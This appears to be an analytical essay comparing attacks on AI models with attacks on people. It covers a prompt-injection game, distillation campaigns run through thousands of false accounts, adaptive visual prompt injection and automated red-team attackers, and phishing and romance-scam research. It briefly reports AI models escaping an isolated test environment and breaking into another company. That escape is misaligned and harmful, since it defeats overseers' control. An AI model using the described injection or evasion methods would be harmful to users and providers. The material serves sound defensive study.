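In November 2024, the developers of an AI agent called Freysa let anyone pay to send it a message and try to make it give away the money in a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Freysa had instructions never to do so. The fee rose with each message, from about $10 to about $450, and most of each fee went into the wallet. The first 481 messages failed. The 482nd falsely described what the agent's payment function did, which led the agent to send out the money as if it were accepting a payment. The sender won about $47,000.

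At the end of the game, when a message cost $450 and the prize was $47,000, sending one made financial sense only if it had about a 1% chance or better of winning. One of the 482 messages succeeded, or about 0.2%, so a typical message was not worth the fee. The fee discouraged guessing, but not players with good reason to expect better odds. Freysa's instructions and the earlier messages were public, so players could study failed attempts for free and test ideas on an ordinary chatbot before paying.

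The fees also made the prize bigger, which a company protecting its own money would avoid. Few companies could charge customers hundreds of dollars a message. Ordinary services cost so little per request that the price of an account matters more than the price of a request.

### False accounts at Anthropic

The largest known campaigns to get around a provider's limits were attempts to copy a model by training another model on its answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. They wanted training data, not jailbreaks, but they needed many requests and a supply of new accounts, as any persistent attacker does.

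Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which opened accounts in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, the reseller replaced it.

The campaigns grew. In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that Anthropic, in a letter to US senators, had blamed operators linked to Alibaba for a campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts between late April and early June. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives higher figures, which partly cover the same traffic.

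| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
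| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic made these counts and attributions itself, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The US government has made similar accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House warning about such campaigns. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. Google had earlier described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

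### How well the provider's measures worked

Per-account quotas would have done little against these campaigns. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, or fewer than six a day for each of its 5,380 accounts. A quota low enough to stop that would make the service useless to ordinary customers.

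Searching for a jailbreak takes far fewer requests. The automated search that broke most of the 12 defences described earlier stopped after 800 tries, which one busy account could make in a day. To bring a practice model closer to its target, Angell and colleagues used 52,000 answers, about 0.03% of Alibaba's total. Quotas mainly hinder attacks that need hundreds of thousands of queries, and attackers can run most of those on an open model.

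Providers can also look for related requests. Anthropic points out that a request for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at the same times. Anthropic used this kind of detection to discover MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The method is less promising against a jailbreak search of only a few hundred varied messages.

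Blocking individual requests didn't stop one company from finding techniques that worked. The company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to get the model to reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of such requests, about 12 out of 12,000 still get through.

Withholding information makes each attempt less useful to the attacker. OpenAI doesn't return word probabilities for its reasoning models, so attackers can't use them to score failed attempts, but several of the attacks described earlier needed only the finished text. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning and returns a coded reference that its service can later use to look up the reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek carried these references into new sessions and got Claude to turn them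 back into text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new accounts on its developer service from changing the messages that come before the model's reasoning. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also strengthened the separation between its models.

Bans moved the traffic more than they reduced it. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to the second. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that change routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. This is the right approach according to the formula, because a hundred accounts help the attacker only if the provider doesn't ban them all at once.

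Identity checks raise the price of an account. Anthropic can require a customer to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. But resellers also use stolen credentials that belong to real companies, and a check at sign-up can't stop someone who takes over an account afterwards. Anthropic's report doesn't give the number of accounts that failed the check or measure how much harder the check made it to replace banned accounts.

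A provider can also limit sensitive uses, such as testing software for security holes, to customers it has vetted. This gives attackers a reason to pose as those customers. In February, Anthropic said that people most often set up false accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and startup programmes, and it tightened the checks on all three.

Stronger safeguards on one model can also lead attackers to switch to another. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. It then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

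Together, the measures may have slowed the copying. On November 26, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. An unnamed source partly attributed the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against copying. One person's account is thin evidence, and Z.ai released a smaller upgrade, GLM-5.4, the same week. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, so any later delays will be hard to attribute to the safeguards alone.

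### Planted pages and emails

Limits on accounts don't apply to someone who plants text for an AI agent to read, because the victim's agent fetches the page or email using the victim's account. The attacker usually can't query that agent or see why an attempt failed, but can practise on a different agent first.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much practice this takes. The tests used mock versions of ten websites, with added pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in. Clicking the pop-up's button either downloaded a file or opened a page where the agent would give away a password or grant a permission. The screen didn't show where the button led. One kind of agent saw only screenshots, while the other also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. Both ran on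 Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

The fixed version of the attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive version, another language model had information about how the defence worked, but not the defence's weights, and rewrote the pop-up after each failure, for up to ten rounds per page. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action under some of the defences.

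| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Agent with page elements, fixed | Agent with page elements, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B: a model that classifies pages | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard: checks the screenshot for signs of an injection | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction: compares each action with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
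| ICD: shows the agent examples of caution | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

Ten rounds of adaptive search undid most of SnapGuard's protection. No practical quota would stop an attacker at ten requests, since NIST allows 100 wrong passwords. Most of the other defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so the adaptive attack's average success rate of about 92% is due more to an easily fooled agent than to the search.

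Zhang and colleagues then took pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B and showed them, without further changes, to agents that had the same defences but ran on two other open models.

| Model | Screenshot agent | Agent with page elements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, used for practice | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 92.2% | 84.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 83.9% | 94.7% |

The attacker sent no queries to the second and third models, so a provider would have had nothing to count. But the new agents may have been almost as easy to fool with the original pop-ups, and all three models are small. Claude Fable 5.1 did far better in the Anthropic browser test described earlier.

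Defenders can also train their filters on the attacks. After Zhang and colleagues trained WARD-2B on their attack pages, the unchanged attack no longer worked at all. But the retrained filter also raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77% for the other agent, up from about 1%. They didn't give the attacker another ten rounds against the retrained filter.

An attack on a web page that thousands of agents will read can be less reliable than one aimed at a single person. Suppose the page hijacks 1% of the agents that visit it, and each failure has a 0.1% chance of leading someone to take the page down. The page then has a 91% chance of hijacking at least one agent before it is removed, and it hijacks about ten on average, because a success doesn't end the attack. If one failure in ten led to removal, the average would fall to about one hijacked agent for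 every ten pages.

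## What identical copies give the defender

A developer can attack a copy of its own model in private, inspect the model's internals, reset it and retry as often as its budget allows. What the developer learns from one instance applies to every other instance with the same weights. On a hosted service, the developer can also update every instance at once by replacing the weights file.

Test results from one copy apply to another only if the conditions match. A test of the bare model doesn't cover an instance with a system prompt, tools or months of notes about its user.

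### Replaying an incident

When an agent does something harmful, its operator can load the same weights, feed in the recorded text and reproduce the failure. The operator can then remove parts of the input to find the cause. If one of 64 documents contained an injection, the operator can find it in six replays by halving the number of possible sources each time.

Even if the model's own calculations are repeatable, its tools may return different results, because web pages and files change. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, ran into this problem at OpenAI. To estimate how often a newer model would misbehave after release, they took past ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last reply and had the newer model write another. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search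 in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. Without such differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

For coding agents, the researchers replaced the live tools with a language model that imitated them. At first, replayed sessions passed for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitator could see the original session, the project's files from that time and a database of past tool responses. That may be good enough to estimate how often something happens, but someone investigating a single incident needs the tools' actual responses, which are available only if the operator recorded them.

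### Developers' automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a language model that the company had trained to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. Reinforcement learning rewarded this attacker for planting text that hijacked the agent. Before submitting an attack, it could try a draft in a simulator, see the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against this attacker and moved all Atlas users to the new version, but published no success rates.

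OpenAI hopes to stay ahead of outside attackers by using its access to its models' weights, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power. It can also read the agent's full reasoning, which it hides from users, so it learns more from each failed attack than an outsider does.

In 2026, OpenAI trained a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computing as it uses for reinforcement learning on a production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI trained it alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red could change one thing that a defender would read, such as a search result, and earned a reward if the defender carried out the planted instruction. The defender earned a reward for resisting the instruction and finishing its user's task. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on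 one narrow kind of attack, but with several it had to look for each defender's weaknesses.

GPT-Red had a higher success rate against GPT-5.1 than human attackers did on scenarios from a 2025 contest. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but did not know exactly how the real system worked. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

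OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on the finished model succeeded less than 4% of the time. One of GPT-Red's best techniques had been to write text that a model mistakes for its own reasoning. In chat tests, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

Finding more attacks doesn't always lead to a better defence. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack programs on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. During the search, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of practice tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers then retrained the model separately on each program's attacks and tested both versions against three new attacks. The strongest new attack hijacked the version trained on PISmith's attacks 47.5% of the time and the version trained on RL-Hammer's 27.5% of the time. Zorz (2026), in *Your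 AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that these rates represent 19 and 11 tasks out of only 40. But the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four comparisons.

He and colleagues think both programs kept rewording a few tricks, so thousands of attacks covered only a few weaknesses. They built a program that earns an extra reward for techniques it hasn't used before. After training on its attacks, agents failed on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when attackers rewrote their text about 250 times. The researchers also changed how they trained the agents, so the variety of attacks may not explain the whole improvement.

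### Learning from a few observed attacks

A provider can also learn from attacks on its users. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a single example helps the defender, using models of that time such as GPT-4o. They took one successful jailbreak from each of six families, had a language model write 1,000 imitations per family aimed at various harmful requests, and trained a filter on the results. Success rates fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions, such as one that used a different code to disguise the request.

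Later systems keep learning while in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that blocked every attack of a new kind after a median of two updates. An untrained version of the filter in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing about 90 of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a filter on a live service through six rounds of retraining on the jailbreaks and harmful topics it had missed.

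The first attacks still get through, and the provider has to notice them. Peng and colleagues assumed that the provider could recognise harmful answers after sending them. The delay matters less for spam, where the harm comes from repetition, than for weapon instructions, where one answer may be enough to cause harm.

Rapid response limits how often an attacker can reuse a successful input. If the provider notices one use in 50, the attacker gets about 50 uses before work on a fix begins. But an attacker who sends the same malicious email to thousands of agents within an hour may finish before the fix is ready.

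### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to show up in testing. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model for which one prompt in a hundred million is a request it should refuse but is likely to comply with. A million test prompts would probably include none of these requests, while ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

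Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to estimate this risk. For each test prompt, they measure p, the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model happened to refuse. They then look at how p grows for the most dangerous prompt in every 100, in every 1,000 and so on. For the most dangerous prompt in n, they find roughly:

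−log p = C × n^(−c)

The constants C and c come from the ten most dangerous test prompts. Suppose p is 0.01% for the most dangerous prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the most dangerous in 1,000. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time n grows tenfold, it will be 5.2 at 10,000 prompts and 3.9 at 100,000, where p is about 2%. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts without seeing a harmful answer could therefore expect some user to send a prompt that gets one about one time in 50.

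Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that users' prompts would resemble the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt to the model.

The forecast can be far too low if the test set lacks a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They propose training models so that the worst failures follow the predicted line, which cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in two simplified tasks.

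A developer may also want to know how often a particular prompt leads to a harmful answer. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of including one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model instead. Each harmful answer is weighted by the real model's probability of giving it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. With this method, 500 samples are enough for a usable estimate.

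Replaying past conversations works well for more common failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, but says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on typical inputs, but an attacker can search for the worst input. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens. At a billion strings a second, a developer could test about 3 × 10^18 in a century. Automated attackers search more efficiently by concentrating on promising inputs, but their failure to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

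Suppose a developer fixes 95 of a model's 100 weaknesses, and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the other five. The attacker then has a 67% chance of finding at least one. If the developer searches harder and leaves only one, the chance falls to 20%. The developer could gain more if the attacker uses a weaker version of the same search, because that kind of search would tend to miss the weaknesses that remain.

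### Whether the head start lasts

GPT-5.6's low failure rate came from a test against the attacker that had helped train it. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks and kinds of task left out of its training, including some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in every set and 89% in the best one, so a considerable share still worked. It resisted all the attacks from the 2025 contest, but the people who wrote them couldn't practise against GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red was also trained less on images, long conversations and jailbreaks.

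A defence that stays fixed gives attackers time to adapt. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an adaptive jailbreak attack succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent, and 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against two fixed defences. New opponents likewise kept beating versions of KataGo trained to resist earlier opponents.

*OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has kept GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release. But OpenAI has published the general method, and open models are only months behind. Someone with enough computing power could probably train a similar attacker, though they would lack access to the target's weights and hidden reasoning. OpenAI's head start seems real but temporary, and OpenAI has to renew it as attackers improve. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

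### Weights that nobody can recall

When OpenAI replaced the Atlas agent, its users didn't have to install a new model. Hosted updates spread mistakes as quickly as fixes, so a filter with too many false alarms would disrupt every customer's work at once. But the provider can undo the update for everyone.

The developer of an open model can publish a repaired version but can't recall the old one. If 10,000 companies use the model and 90% install the repair, attackers can still use the old flaw against the other 1,000, and can keep testing attacks on their own copies of the old version. Anyone who wants the model's help with a crime can also keep using the old version. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

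The developer can't monitor downloaded copies, so it can't learn from new attacks on them or replay an incident unless the operator sends the records. A company that hosts an open model for customers can monitor and patch its own instances, but it sees only its own traffic.

Hosted services have a similar problem when they keep old models available. GPT-Red's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models, so an attacker may do better by choosing an older model. The provider can solve this by retiring old models, although customers then have to adapt their products to newer ones.

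### The security case for open weights

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff didn't notice for several days. Many AI companies then signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open weights (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Dozens, led by Nvidia, also formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open tools for defending against cyberattacks. The letter argued that open weights can strengthen safety and cybersecurity (TechRadar, *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*). Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but the incident supports part of their case because it showed that a company can keep its weights secret and still lose control of its models.

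Open weights let outsiders check a developer's work without its permission. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about a leading model's behaviour is often available only to the company that built it. Researchers at three universities (He and colleagues) could retrain Qwen3-4B and compare the results because its weights were public. The developer of a closed model can shut researchers out, as OpenAI did when it suspended the account of a team with a grant to study jailbreaks.

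More outside researchers should also find more weaknesses. In the example with five remaining weaknesses, ten independent groups, each with a 20% chance of finding any given weakness, would together find about 89% of them on average. This improves security only if the groups report what they find and users install the repairs. An attacker who reads about a weakness can use it on every unrepaired copy.

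Researchers can do some of this work without the weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were to produce extremely long, expensive answers. The method used only the models' replies and needed as few as 200 queries per estimate. OpenAI also repeated its replay method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. Outsiders could use the same conversations to test any model they can query, but they couldn't inspect a closed model's internals or retrain it.

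A company that runs its own copy of an open model also depends less on a single supplier, because it can keep using the exact version it tested even if the developer withdraws it or goes out of business. But the company has to do its own testing, monitoring and patching. In *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, Maor (2026) writes that organisations choose open models for lower costs, data privacy and greater control, but warns that many neglect the risks. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* raises similar concerns.

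Much of the outside research in 2026 used small models such as Qwen3-4B, which are of limited use to a sophisticated attacker. Publishing more capable models would let researchers study the systems that could do the most damage, but it would also give attackers permanent access to them.

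## How attacks on people compare

Someone who wants to deceive a particular bank clerk can't practice on an exact copy of the clerk, read the clerk's thoughts, or erase the clerk's memory of a failed attempt. The clerk may grow suspicious and ask a colleague, and a story that fools this clerk may not fool another. But experiments with thousands of employees suggest that some of these obstacles protect people less than one might expect.

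### Whether people learn from being fooled

A phishing email is disguised as a message from a trustworthy sender to get the reader to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Many employers test their staff with harmless imitations, so researchers have records of the same people facing repeated simulated attacks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest phishing studies, followed 19,789 employees of a Californian hospital group who received one test email a month for eight months. The share of recipients fooled varied widely with the wording, from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about vacation policy. After eight months, 56% of employees had clicked on at least one link, up from 9.7% after the first month.

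If all employees had been equally easy to fool, about two-thirds would have clicked by the end. The curve flattens because some targets are harder than others, as it does for a list of attack goals against a model. But an attacker with eight ordinary emails and no knowledge of the recipients would still have fooled more than half of the staff. The hospital had set its email system to let the tests through, so real attackers would have reached fewer people.

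*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found lower rates at a large company with a more varied workforce. Of the 14,733 participants, 32% clicked at least once and 25% then did something dangerous, such as entering a password. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed older records from a university.

| Study | Employees | Test emails per person | Emails clicked | Clicked at least once |
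|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | 5.7% | 32% |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | About 10 in under four years | 12.5% | No figure |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | Up to 8 in eight months | About 13% | 56% |

The university's records don't show that people become warier after falling for a trick, an advantage that a model loses when it is reset. Employees who had clicked on one test email went on to click on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't, even though every click had led to a page of advice about phishing. Most of the gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking once still raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

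The increase was larger when the next email resembled the last. The upper estimate was 4.1 points when the two emails shared no persuasive cues, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and 11.1 points when they used all the same ones. An attacker may therefore do better by repeating a trick that worked on someone than by switching to a new one. Advice pages that combined an emotional or rule-of-thumb message with a request to report suspicious emails almost eliminated the increase.

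Training did little to reduce clicks in the two studies that compared trained employees with an untrained group. In the hospital study, training lowered the average click rate by 1.7 points, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, employees who received training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for those who didn't. Many of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe.

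*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports much better results from a company with over 1,300 employees. Susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months of continuous training, and about 70% of those who fell for one email never did so again. But as Ho and colleagues point out, click rates can also fall because the later emails are less convincing. The 70% figure is weak evidence of learning, since 69% of the people who clicked in Lain and colleagues' study also clicked only once, even though training didn't help there.

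None of these employees lost anything from their mistakes. Someone who had lost their savings would probably remember the lesson better, so the studies may understate how much memory protects people from serious fraud.

### Trying someone else instead

An attacker who can't reset a person can move on to another one. At a click rate of 5.7%, an email to 100 employees has a 99.7% chance of fooling at least one, which is enough for an attacker who wants to get into a company's network and can use any employee's password. Differences between people slow down an attacker who keeps trying the same person, but not one who tries a new person each time, because each new target is as likely as the last to be easy to fool.

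The main risk for such an attacker is that the recipients talk to each other or to the IT department. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. They estimate that if 100 people in a company of 1,000 received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. Over five months, employees' reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

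Organised fraud takes the strategy of moving on much further. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, many of whom had been trafficked. In this fraud, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. At one operation with about 300 staff, 87% only found victims and won their trust, working from scripts and playbooks. Senior staff revised the scripts and took over when it was time to ask for money.

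Workers collected details about each target in the first few conversations, and the team used those details to decide whether to continue. They dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts, so the scripts never had to work on sceptical people. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a job chosen because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. The scammers moved promising targets to encrypted apps, where the original platform could no longer protect them.

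The interviews describe how the operations refined their scripts but don't measure how much the revisions helped. The scams clearly work on a large scale, though. According to figures cited by Gressel and colleagues, accounts linked to them laundered more than $75 billion in four years, while the authorities caught fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators. If a scammer succeeds with one target in a hundred and has a 0.05% chance of arrest after each failure, the formula for account bans gives a 95% chance of success before arrest. The actual chance of arrest after each failure is probably far lower.

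Language models can make scammers easier to copy, though each victim is still unique. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT at work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Some managers had begun to distribute collections of prompts that had worked well. A fully automated operation could adopt a better way of winning trust in every conversation at once, without retraining workers.

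Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could build that trust. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old models. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two kinds of partner recommended different apps, so the AI may not have the same advantage over experienced scammers.

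### Practising on a model of other people

Scammers refine their scripts by trial and error on real victims, but an attacker could also fit a model to people's past behaviour and practise on that. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this with three simple games. For each one, they recorded people playing under ordinary conditions and trained a small neural network to predict the players' choices. Training adjusted the network to make this number as small as possible:

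L = −Σ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the choice a player made, and the sum runs over every choice by every player. The researchers then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to manipulate it. The adversary trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people. Finally, they tested the adversary on new players.

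In the first game, a player repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward. The adversary decided before each round which squares would give a reward, and its goal was to make the player prefer one of them, the target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. The researchers fitted the network to 484 earlier players and tested the adversary on 157 new ones, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

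The adversary rewarded the target square when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to see them. It fed each player's choices into the network, so it could adjust to new players.

This is transfer from a surrogate. The adversary did somewhat better against the network it was trained against, which chose the target 76% of the time, but most of the effect carried over to new people. A poor surrogate would have been much less useful. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, which then chose the target 73% of the time. When that adversary was used against the network fitted to people, the network chose the target only 58% of the time.

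The second game tested whether an attack planned in advance could work without seeing how the player responded. Players had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 rounds. The adversary, trained on a network fitted to data from 770 people, controlled only the order of the symbols. It placed more rare symbols towards the end, when people make more mistakes. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

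The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, the player received 20 units of money and sent some amount I to the adversary. The researchers tripled this amount, and the adversary returned some part R of the total. The earnings in each round were:

player: 20 − I + R

adversary: 3I − R

The researchers recorded 232 people playing against a partner that returned random amounts, and fitted the network to their choices. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two sides' total earnings equal. The profit-seeking adversary returned a lot at first, cut its repayments sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 new players, it earned more than the random partner or the fair adversary. The fair adversary, tested on 155 others, left a smaller gap between the two sides' earnings than the random partner did.

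The networks that simulated people's choices had at most ten internal cells, so the adversaries exploited habits simple enough for a tiny model to capture. But the games lacked most of what protects people in ordinary life. Players had only a few options, pennies at stake, and no reason to suspect manipulation or consult anyone. The results suggest that individual differences alone offer little protection when people make the same small choice over and over, as they do in many apps. It is unclear from these results whether the method would work on someone deciding whether to transfer their savings.

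### Pictures altered to fool machines

A surrogate for human vision doesn't have to be fitted to people's behaviour. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) altered photographs to make a group of image classifiers mislabel them, then showed them to people. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of a photograph that showed neither a cat nor a truck. One version had been altered so that classifiers would label it a cat, and the other so that they would label it a truck. Participants had to pick the one that looked more like a cat, and could look for as long as they liked.

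Across three experiments of this type, each with nearly 400 people, participants picked the version that the classifiers favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest alteration, which changed each pixel's brightness by at most 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people in the cat-and-truck experiment agreed with the classifiers 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures agreed 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small by the usual convention, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread of individual results) of about 0.2.

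The effect was larger in another experiment, where 38 people briefly saw more heavily altered pictures. Their error rate rose by 4 to 9 points, with a Cohen's d of 0.66, although the alterations may have hidden some useful details. When people only had to name what a picture showed, they made few mistakes, even with the strongest alterations from the experiments with longer viewing times.

Better surrogates may produce stronger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used classifiers trained to withstand altered pictures, which makes their judgements more like people's. The researchers used them to find small changes that strongly disrupted or redirected what people reported seeing. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

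The way a question is asked also affects how much people and machines seem to agree. One classifier labelled a picture of a bright orange curve as a volcano. A person might also pick "volcano" if the other options look nothing like the curve, so *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) added the options "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Veerabadran and colleagues cite this research as arguing that the agreement is weak and depends on the pictures and the experiment's design. Their own comparisons avoid part of the problem by giving people two versions of one picture.

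A shift from 50% to 52% is useless to someone trying to fool one particular person. Among a million people, it would mean 20,000 extra choices in the attacker's favor if the effect carried over to decisions that matter. The experiments tested only forced choices between near-identical pictures.

### Simulations of particular people

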